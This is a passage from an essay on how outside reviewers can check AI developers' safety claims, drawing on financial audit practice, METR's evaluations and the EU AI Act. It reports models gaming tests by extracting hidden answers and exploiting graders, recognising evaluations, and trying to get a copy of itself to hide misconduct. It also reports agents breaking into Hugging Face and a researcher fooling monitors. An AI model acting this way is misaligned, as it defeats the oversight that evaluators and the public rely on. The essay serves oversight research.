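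METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and fits a curve to the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the answer depended heavily on the choice:

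| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To see why the gap can be so large, suppose ten tasks would each take a person about 20 hours, and a model solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the evaluator drops the tasks where the model cheated. Only the 70% rate is above half, so the scoring rule determines whether the time horizon is longer or shorter than 20 hours. A suite has few very long tasks, so a handful of cheating attempts on them can shift the whole curve.

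Each rule suits a different question. A customer who wants to know whether the model will do a job as asked should count cheating as failure. But someone worried about what the model could do if it tried learns little from a run in which it cheated, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those runs out suits that second question better, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any cheating it missed would have counted as success and pushed the estimate up.

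METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the organisation under review, had shared with it.

Independent testing prevents the developer from choosing which results to show, but the model can still affect the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. The PCAOB's warning about observation concerns employees, but it also applies to a model that can tell when it is being tested. An outsider's test doesn't solve this problem and may be easier for a model to recognise if it looks less like ordinary work.

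### What the developer still controls

An evaluator usually reaches a closed model through an API, which sends requests to the developer's computers and returns the replies. The developer decides which version of the model is used, which safeguards are switched on and what hidden instructions the model receives. Under AS 2310, auditors may use an intermediary to carry electronic confirmations, but not if the company being audited can override the intermediary's controls against tampering. A developer's API would fail that test because the developer runs it. An auditor can write to the bank without the intermediary, but an evaluator who cannot get a copy of the model has to use the API.

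Usage limits determine how rare a problem the evaluator can find. By the same calculation as for tracing, *n* runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.03% for 10,000. A developer that allows only a few hundred runs therefore prevents the evaluator from drawing conclusions about failures that happen once in 5,000 runs, even if the developer never sees the test.

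The investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI in similar ways. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free API credits and needed unusually high usage limits to process so much text. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.

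They used some of the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and acknowledged as a limitation that some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. A reviewer in this position could repeat part of the search with another company's model, if the developer lets the transcripts leave its systems. The reviewer could also hide known cases of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the model flags. If it flags all of 20 randomly chosen cases, it probably misses fewer than 14% of cases like them. That figure is weak evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

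### Checking which model answered

Suppose Larch gives its reviewer a cautious version of its model and sells customers a less cautious one. This could happen innocently, if Larch updated the public version a week after the test. The simplest check is to open an ordinary customer account, under a name Larch won't recognise, and send the same prompts to both versions.

If the reviewer's version refuses 95% of dangerous requests and the public version refuses 90%, the reviewer would need to send about 430 requests to each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If Larch's service sent only one in ten public requests to the weaker model and the rest to the version the reviewer tested, the public refusal rate would be 94.5%, and the reviewer would need to send about 31,000 requests to each.

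Comparing whole replies uses more information than counting refusals. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected several replies to each prompt from two sources and tested whether replies from the same source resembled each other more than replies from different sources. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave replies that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. Providers often store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can change its replies, so a difference does not prove deception.

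Gao and colleagues could use Meta's published models as a reference because anyone can download them. Only the developer has the original of a closed model, so an outsider can compare two services, or the same service at two different times, but cannot check either against the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution by Will Cai and colleagues, found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting subtle changes and providers that adapt to the test. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token give much stronger evidence, but many services do not reveal them.

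Special hardware could provide a more direct check. Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. Larch would load its model there without showing it to the reviewer, and the reviewer would load the test questions without showing them to Larch. The chip would hash the model and the test program, then use a key built in by its maker to sign the hash together with the results. Anyone could then verify which model and program had produced the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that ran safety benchmarks on a Llama model in this way.

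The signed hash identifies the model that was tested. Showing that customers get the same model would require the public service to run in attested hardware too and produce a matching hash. The hash would also need to cover the hidden instructions and safety filters, since Larch could change the model's behaviour by changing those alone. The reviewer would still have to trust the chip's maker, and people with physical access to such chips have sometimes broken their protection. None of this would have helped METR with the cheating, because the model that cheated was the one METR meant to test.

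A match can also go out of date the next day. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that software continuously monitor a developer's API for changes in behaviour. A reviewer could start a simple version of this monitoring without the developer's help by sending the same few hundred prompts from a customer account every week.

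### Who could confirm an AI incident

When a developer's incident log lists 40 incidents, a reviewer would like to ask someone outside the organisation whether there were more. No institution has records of AI incidents as complete as a bank's records of its customers' balances, but some outsiders have partial information.

| Source | What it may be able to confirm | Why its answer may be wrong or incomplete |
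|---|---|---|
| Victims | What happened on their own systems, and when | They may not have noticed the attack, may not know which model was behind it, or may want to hide their own weak security |
| Cloud providers | How much computing the developer used, when jobs ran, and sometimes where data went | They may have invested in the developer, and they don't normally read what a model wrote |
| Insurers | Claims and the losses behind them | They mostly know what the insured company told them |

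Insurers are probably the weakest of the three, because much of their information comes through the developer. They may also insure little of the risk. Brundage and colleagues note that governments have yet to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk will receive few claims about it.

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to the bank. They keep records for billing and could send the list of 400 runs directly to Larch's reviewer, who would not have to trust Larch's copy. The reviewer should ask an open question, such as "Which jobs did Larch run in July?", as an auditor does with a blank form. If the reviewer asks "Larch reports 60 runs. Do you agree?", the provider may say yes without checking. The provider will probably need Larch's permission to answer, so the reviewer should get that permission in writing at the start,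 before anyone knows which month will matter.

The victim of an incident can disclose it independently of the organisation under review. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it on 16 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July. The public therefore learned of the break-in without depending on OpenAI to report it. But a victim has evidence only from its own side. Hugging Face could record which files the intruders opened, but it could not read their reasons for breaking in because it had no access to the agents' chain of thought.

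Its server logs could still have helped to test OpenAI's records. A reviewer could have drawn 100 of the intruders' actions at random from the logs and looked for each in the transcripts, much as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board. Unlike the copy of the board, the logs would not have come from OpenAI. Servers also normally record the time of each request, so the logs might have supplied some of the exact times missing from the transcripts.

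Reports from several victims can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has listed. Suppose a reviewer learns of ten incidents from victims and finds six of them among the 40 in Larch's log. This suggests that the log covers about 60% of all incidents, which would put the total at about 40 / 0.6, or 67. The estimate assumes that Larch is equally likely to log incidents that victims noticed and ones they missed. Larch is probably more likely to log the ones victims noticed, because they tend to be more serious and someone has complained about them. The true total would then be higher than 67. With only ten reports the estimate is also very uncertain, but the four missing incidents show that the log is incomplete and give the reviewer specific cases to ask Larch about.

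## Weighing the organisation's own assessments and assurances

A reviewer who asks Larch about the four incidents missing from its log will get Larch's own account. The developer's staff are also the only people who know many other things, such as how they trained the model or whether a colleague objected to releasing it. Auditors question managers about such matters in every audit, and under their rules the answers carry some weight, but not enough to settle anything important.

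### Signed letters and spoken answers

Near the end of an audit, the company's senior managers sign a letter of written representations. In it, they typically state that they have given the auditor all the relevant records, that the accounts include every transaction, and that they have disclosed any fraud they know about. Under both the international standard, ISA 580, and the US standard, the PCAOB's AS 2805, the auditor must ask for the letter but may not substitute it for other work.

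The accounts are already management's claim, and the signed letter mostly repeats it. Managers who invented sales will sign a letter saying that the sales are real, and managers who forgot a debt will leave it out of both the accounts and the letter.

The auditor still has good reasons to ask managers for signed statements. A manager who might guess in conversation may check a specific sentence before signing it. If management refuses to sign, AS 2805 treats the refusal as a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps the auditor from getting evidence needed for the conclusion, and the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. Some facts are also known only to managers. For example, there may be no document that proves a company plans to close a division, so the auditor has to ask the managers what they intend.

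A signed statement should change a reviewer's mind only if the organisation would have been unlikely to sign it if it were false. Suppose Larch's reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an earlier test contradicts the results Larch has reported. Larch then signs a statement that no such test exists. If Larch would have signed nine times out of ten even with a contradictory test in its files, perhaps because the signatory wouldn't have heard of it, the probability falls only to about 9%. If Larch would have signed only one time in ten, it falls to about 1%. The reviewer should therefore ask who is signing and what they checked, because an engineer who has searched the test database is more likely to know about a contradictory test than an executive who hasn't asked anyone.

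Under paragraph .17 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, inquiry of company staff is not enough by itself to support conclusions about either assertions or controls. Some staff lie, as Oliver Bellenhaus of Wirecard did, but honest people can also be wrong about their own work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster.

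### Experts the company hires

Companies often support a difficult figure with an expert's report, such as an engineer's estimate of how much oil a field contains. The PCAOB calls these experts the company's specialists, whether they are employees or hired from outside. Appendix A of AS 1105 requires the auditor to assess the specialist's skill and find out whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgement, for example through fees, ownership, contract terms or family ties.

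The auditor must have more persuasive evidence about the expert's work when the company has more influence over the expert, the expert is less skilled, the figure matters more to the conclusion, or the risk of error is greater.

The auditor also has to test the accuracy and completeness of the data the company gave the expert, and evaluate the expert's main assumptions and methods. If an oil company gave an independent engineer measurements from only the best 12 of its 30 wells, the engineer could do flawless work and still produce a figure that was far too high.

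### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

PwC's reports gave an opinion on the assertion by Facebook's management that its privacy programme was effective. PwC tested the controls that Facebook had described, using criteria specific to the company. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

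In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned from a newspaper that a researcher had collected users' data through a quiz app and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. PwC's favourable opinion did not warn the public, and most people first heard about the problem in March 2018.

An assessor who tests whether a company follows its own procedures may learn little about whether those procedures are adequate. Facebook had rules for outside apps, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that it had done too little about apps it knew were breaking them. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC said that under the new terms the assessor must independently gather facts, take samples and run tests, and must not rely "primarily" on management's assertions or attestations. The assessor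 can still use management's statements, but only as secondary evidence.

An AI developer could commission a similar assessment by asking a reviewer to confirm that the developer follows its own safety policy. The reviewer could do this carefully and honestly even if the policy ignores the main danger. A reader should therefore check who wrote the criteria before giving the result much weight.

### CrowdStrike and the Hugging Face attack

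OpenAI states in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. Appendix A does not apply to experts in information technology, but its questions about skill and influence are useful here. CrowdStrike has the relevant skills, but OpenAI chose it and also wanted its advice on what to fix, so its position differs from that of an investigator appointed by a regulator.

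The introduction to OpenAI's report does not list the findings that CrowdStrike validated or the records it used. A reviewer would need both before relying on CrowdStrike's validation. If CrowdStrike analysed logs that OpenAI had selected, its agreement would support OpenAI's reading of those logs but not the claim that the logs were complete.

Some of OpenAI's findings are also much easier to check than others. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face could check both numbers against its own records. OpenAI also reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and that on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop it. An outside expert could check this against the alert and the staff's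 messages.

It would be harder to validate OpenAI's statement that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see how significant the agents' message board was. An expert could search the leaders' messages for signs that they did understand its significance. Such signs would refute the statement, but their absence would support it only weakly, because people don't write down everything they know.

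OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research separately to assess the models' behaviour. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Refusing payment removes the most obvious form of influence, but the developer still controls what METR can see.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, introduced what METR calls an assurance checklist. An evaluator who sees a model fail a task may not know why. The model may lack the ability or be hiding it, or the developer may have tools that would have helped it succeed. METR therefore wrote down the assumptions behind its conclusions and asked OpenAI about them. According to METR's progress report for that summer, the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model were not misleading.

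In an online discussion, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the public report left out some details of the checklist and its specific wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR soon gave Anthropic a checklist that it describes as similar, and published the questions in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They show what a developer in this position has to vouch for. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each of about ten assumptions, including these:

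- It had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant dangerous capability.
- It had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its chain of thought, and the text METR saw was the original, not a summary.
- It had never seen the model deliberately do badly in a test, at any stage of training, and had run monitoring that should have noticed.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
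- It had not withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which METR did not publish. This precaution takes little effort and is sensible because the people who did the work are the most likely to spot a false answer.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it published a summary of OpenAI's assertions next to the assumptions they supported. METR had sent OpenAI its questions on 5 November and received the most critical answers on 10 November, four days before it sent OpenAI a draft report. METR wrote that it had not verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true.

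That admission makes the report more useful, because readers can see what depends on OpenAI's word. For example, METR found no sign in 81 transcripts that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. That finding is more reassuring if OpenAI did not train the model to keep such thoughts out of its chain of thought, and OpenAI said it had not.

In early 2026 METR turned the checklist into a questionnaire for a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its Frontier Risk Report. The pilot examined each company's most capable internal models and how the company used them, whereas the checklists had supported judgements about particular models. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists some of the information the companies provided, including details of their models' architecture and monitoring, and statements that they had not intentionally trained the models'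 reasoning to look legible.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI supplied updated answers on the questionnaire's key claims. A reviewer who asks the same questions every few months can compare the answers and follow up any that change. An answer that never changes also deserves a follow-up, since the developer may have copied it from the last form.

### How an answer changed under questioning

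METR's 2025 review of Anthropic shows why it helps to ask for details. In its own report, Anthropic had judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

METR received an unredacted draft of the report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the answers to the checklist. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

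Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Training a large model involves many people and separate processes, so whoever filled in the checklist may not have known about all of them. A signature on the first answer would have made it look more reliable without making it more accurate.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact both volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the answers.

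One interview is a weak test. If one in five of the employees with relevant knowledge knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, a single interviewee chosen at random would have only a 20% chance of revealing the error. METR would need 14 interviews for a 95% chance of hearing about it. Volunteers may also be unusually comfortable with what their employer has said, so it matters that METR could approach other people too.

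Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. It later explained some of its methods, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic relied partly on the idea that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn to act on bad motives, or to recognise a test, without needing to write about it. Anthropic's monitoring could then miss a problem. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, mainly because the model's abilities were limited, so the objection will probably matter more for stronger models.

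### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted version in February 2026, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found significant weaknesses in the evidence.

One weakness was in the evidence about what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey in which none of the 16 participants believed that, within three months, better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that this phrasing overstated the result. Three participants had first said it was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

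The five may have misread the question, and following up is a reasonable way to find out. But if Anthropic followed up only with those who gave the worrying answer, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR also thought the follow-up might have pressured the five. Anthropic could have reduced both problems by having an outsider question all 16 and by reporting the original answers alongside the final ones.

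METR's other main concern was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests as tests. The model had cheated on METR's own tasks, and METR suspected that Anthropic's assessment had missed other misconduct. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record was useful evidence because much of it did not depend on Anthropic.

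Anthropic privately told METR about problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without being noticed. The true score was probably lower than reported, so METR became slightly less worried about that ability. But it also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An auditor who finds a mistake in one of a company's records is supposed to reason the same way, even when the mistake made the company look worse.

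### Reviews of the later risk reports

Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover several kinds of danger. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI automating research and development. It did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low, and METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept that finding. METR was judging the argument, so the conclusion could still be right.

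Outside reviewers examined two sections of the next report, from August 2026, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps and contradictions in its argument, but have to take its facts largely as given.

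METR also had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The sections covered different subjects, so the reviews do not measure the value of better access.

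Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, outside reviewers examine the company's risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions. In September, Anthropic went further and committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Jurkovic and colleagues note that they began their work before Anthropic's announcement on independent evaluators, which describes more access than they had.

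### Bad news that the developer volunteers

Statements that harm the organisation making them are usually more credible than statements that help it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. There is little reason to doubt this admission, but if a reviewer had asked during those eleven months whether the safeguard was working, an honest employee would probably have said yes.

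In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring because the company had disclosed alarming things it didn't have to, provided it wasn't leaving out the worst of them. A reviewer can't confirm that condition by reading the report, since a developer that wanted to hide one serious problem might admit to several smaller ones.

METR drew similar reassurance from incidents that OpenAI shared during the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that more serious misconduct would probably show up too. It also warned that if later models appeared much better behaved, they might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release could not distinguish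 better behaviour from better concealment, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### An index rated by the developer's own models

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings, so Claude was involved both in the work and in judging who had led it.

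In February, when people led nearly everything, the figure was under 1%, so the rating model rarely credited Claude that month with work that people had led. If the same model rated both months by the same rules and its error rate did not change, such errors can explain at most about one percentage point of the 26%.

However, the work itself changed, and by August there may have been many more projects to which Claude and a researcher had both contributed a great deal. These are the hardest to classify. To test the index, a reviewer could draw 200 projects at random and ask people outside Anthropic to rate them without seeing the model's ratings. If they judged that Claude had led 26% of the sample, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. A model from another company could rate the full set.

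In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff also gave a much higher estimate of AI's effect, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into answering and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If people do half of their work 12 times faster and the other half at the old speed, they finish everything only about 1.8 times faster.

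In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR based its own estimate on changes in the models' abilities. Infobae reports that these abilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its own use of data from unreleased models. The two figures support each other less than independent estimates would, because METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark results, and an error in the index would have affected both.

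### Deciding which assurances to test

A reviewer has limited time and should spend it on assurances that matter to the conclusion and that evidence could contradict. The assurances in METR's work vary widely in how far a reviewer can check them:

| What the reviewer can do | Example of an assurance | What remains uncertain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test it | "Our software detects AI agents that misbehave" | Whether it would detect methods that the reviewer did not try |
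| Check that it is consistent with other evidence | "The model's abilities are what we would expect from the computing power used to train it" | Whether a different explanation fits the same evidence |
| Take it on trust | "We know of nothing that directly contradicts your results" | Almost everything, including how hard anyone looked |

METR tested the assurance about monitoring by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving model. This produced a more detailed answer than a questionnaire or signed letter could have. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

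METR could check only whether OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's training was consistent with the model's measured ability. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and this result fitted the existing trend. A large, undisclosed jump in ability would probably have shown up in the measurement, but METR could not infer from it how much computing power OpenAI had used.

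How far a reviewer can check an assurance depends on their access as well as on what the assurance is about. An outsider has to take a developer's word that it never penalised a model for writing about deception. Someone with the training code and records could search them for such penalties, much as Anthropic did when METR questioned its first answer. Before accepting an assurance on trust, the reviewer should ask what record could disprove it and whether the developer will provide that record.

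The remaining assurances need close reading because their wording can be vague or narrow. "We know of nothing" may reflect what one employee knows or the result of a week-long search, and a statement that nothing "directly contradicts" a claim may leave out a result that is merely worrying. The reviewer can ask the developer which people it consulted, which files it searched, and which results came close to contradicting the claim.

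The reviewer should then work out what would follow if each assurance were false. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought, METR's reading of the transcripts would have been worth much less. METR would still have had its own measurements, which put the model's time horizon at only about 30 minutes for an 80% success rate, so its conclusion would have been weaker but might still have held. By contrast, METR's forecast of the next six months assumed that there would be no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. OpenAI had given METR confidential information about these assumptions, so readers could not judge how safe they were.

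## Judging what the organisation would lose by misleading a reviewer

When a reviewer has to take a developer's word, they can trust it more if a lie would probably be discovered and would hurt the developer badly. Suppose Larch could gain $50 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing its model three months earlier. A $1 million fine would leave the lie profitable even if discovery were certain, but a $300 million fine would make it unprofitable if the chance of discovery were above one in six. Other penalties can matter more than fines. The suspension of Cruise's permits, for example, probably hurt it more than its fines did.

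Penalties are better at deterring lies than at preventing false statements made in ignorance. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that an earlier test contradicts Larch's results, and that in four out of ten such cases the person signing Larch's denial has never heard of the test. If the penalty stops every deliberate lie, a signed denial lowers the probability of a contradictory test to about 4%. Lowering it further requires giving the person signing a reason to search the files first.

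### Lying to a financial auditor

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives company officers a reason not to mislead auditors in Rule 13b2-2. The part of the rule that dates from 1979, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2*, forbids directors and officers from making materially false statements to an accountant or leaving out material facts. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and told the SEC to go further. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) added a ban on any action to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor.

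An officer breaks the new part of the rule if the officer "knew or should have known" that the action, if it worked, could make the accounts materially misleading. Several commenters wanted the SEC to require an intent to deceive, but it refused. Carelessness can therefore be enough, so an officer has good reason to check a claim before assuring the auditor of it. The rule also covers attempts that fail.

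The SEC's rule against improperly influencing auditors extends to outsiders who act at an officer's direction, such as a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation or a lawyer who presses the auditor to narrow the audit. The SEC interprets "direction" more broadly than supervision, so the outsider need not work for the company. A rule like this would have suited the Wirecard case, where much of the false evidence came from the trustee and business partners. The SEC's examples of improper influence include offering the auditor a future job, threatening to cancel the audit contract, and trying to remove a partner who objects to the accounts.

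Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report personally. They must also certify that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud involving management. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Prison punishes the person who signed, while a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders, who usually had no part in the lie.

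The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. An auditor who accepts poor evidence to please a client therefore runs some risk that an inspector will examine that audit.

None of this protects an AI safety reviewer. Rule 13b2-2 concerns audits of financial statements, so a developer that gave METR a false answer about its training methods would not break the rule.

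### The Gujarat experiment

Formal penalties achieve little if the person checking would rather not find problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. An outside firm, which the plant normally chooses and pays, visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor whose reports prove inaccurate can lose its certification, but the regulator, auditors and plants all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

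Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
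- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was less than proper measurements would usually have cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

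Near the end, the engineers rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, while the engineers found only 56% within it. The study's estimate that 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant comes from this difference. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

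Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned it than at plants it audited under the old system, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the effect. The researchers give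 reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they were introduced together. Auditors reported much more pollution when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the money mattered, but the researchers did not assign that change at random. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

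AI developers usually choose their outside reviewers, as the plants chose theirs. A reviewer that refuses payment, as METR does, still needs the developer to grant access next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Assigning reviewers at random may be hard while so few organisations can do the work. Rechecking would be easier to copy, since a second reviewer could repeat a random fifth of the first reviewer's tests, selected after the first has reported.

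### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest of the main AI laws to the Gujarat arrangement, because a public authority can choose the examiner. Article 91 of the act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they supply.

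Under *Article 101* in the Commission's text, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the developer was only negligent. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The copy of the act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, shows that the same maximum applies if a developer withholds access to a model that the Commission has asked to examine.

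In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how the European Commission will use these powers. The Commission can ask for all the access that a developer's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is doing with the model. That matters for surprise tests, because a developer that can read the examiner's prompts can prepare the model for the next round.

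The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. In judging their independence, it must consider shared owners or staff and any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot pick one.

The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer that lies successfully is still exposed if the truth comes out later. In urgent cases, it can also order a model kept off the market before opening formal proceedings. A developer racing to release a model may fear such an order more than a fine.

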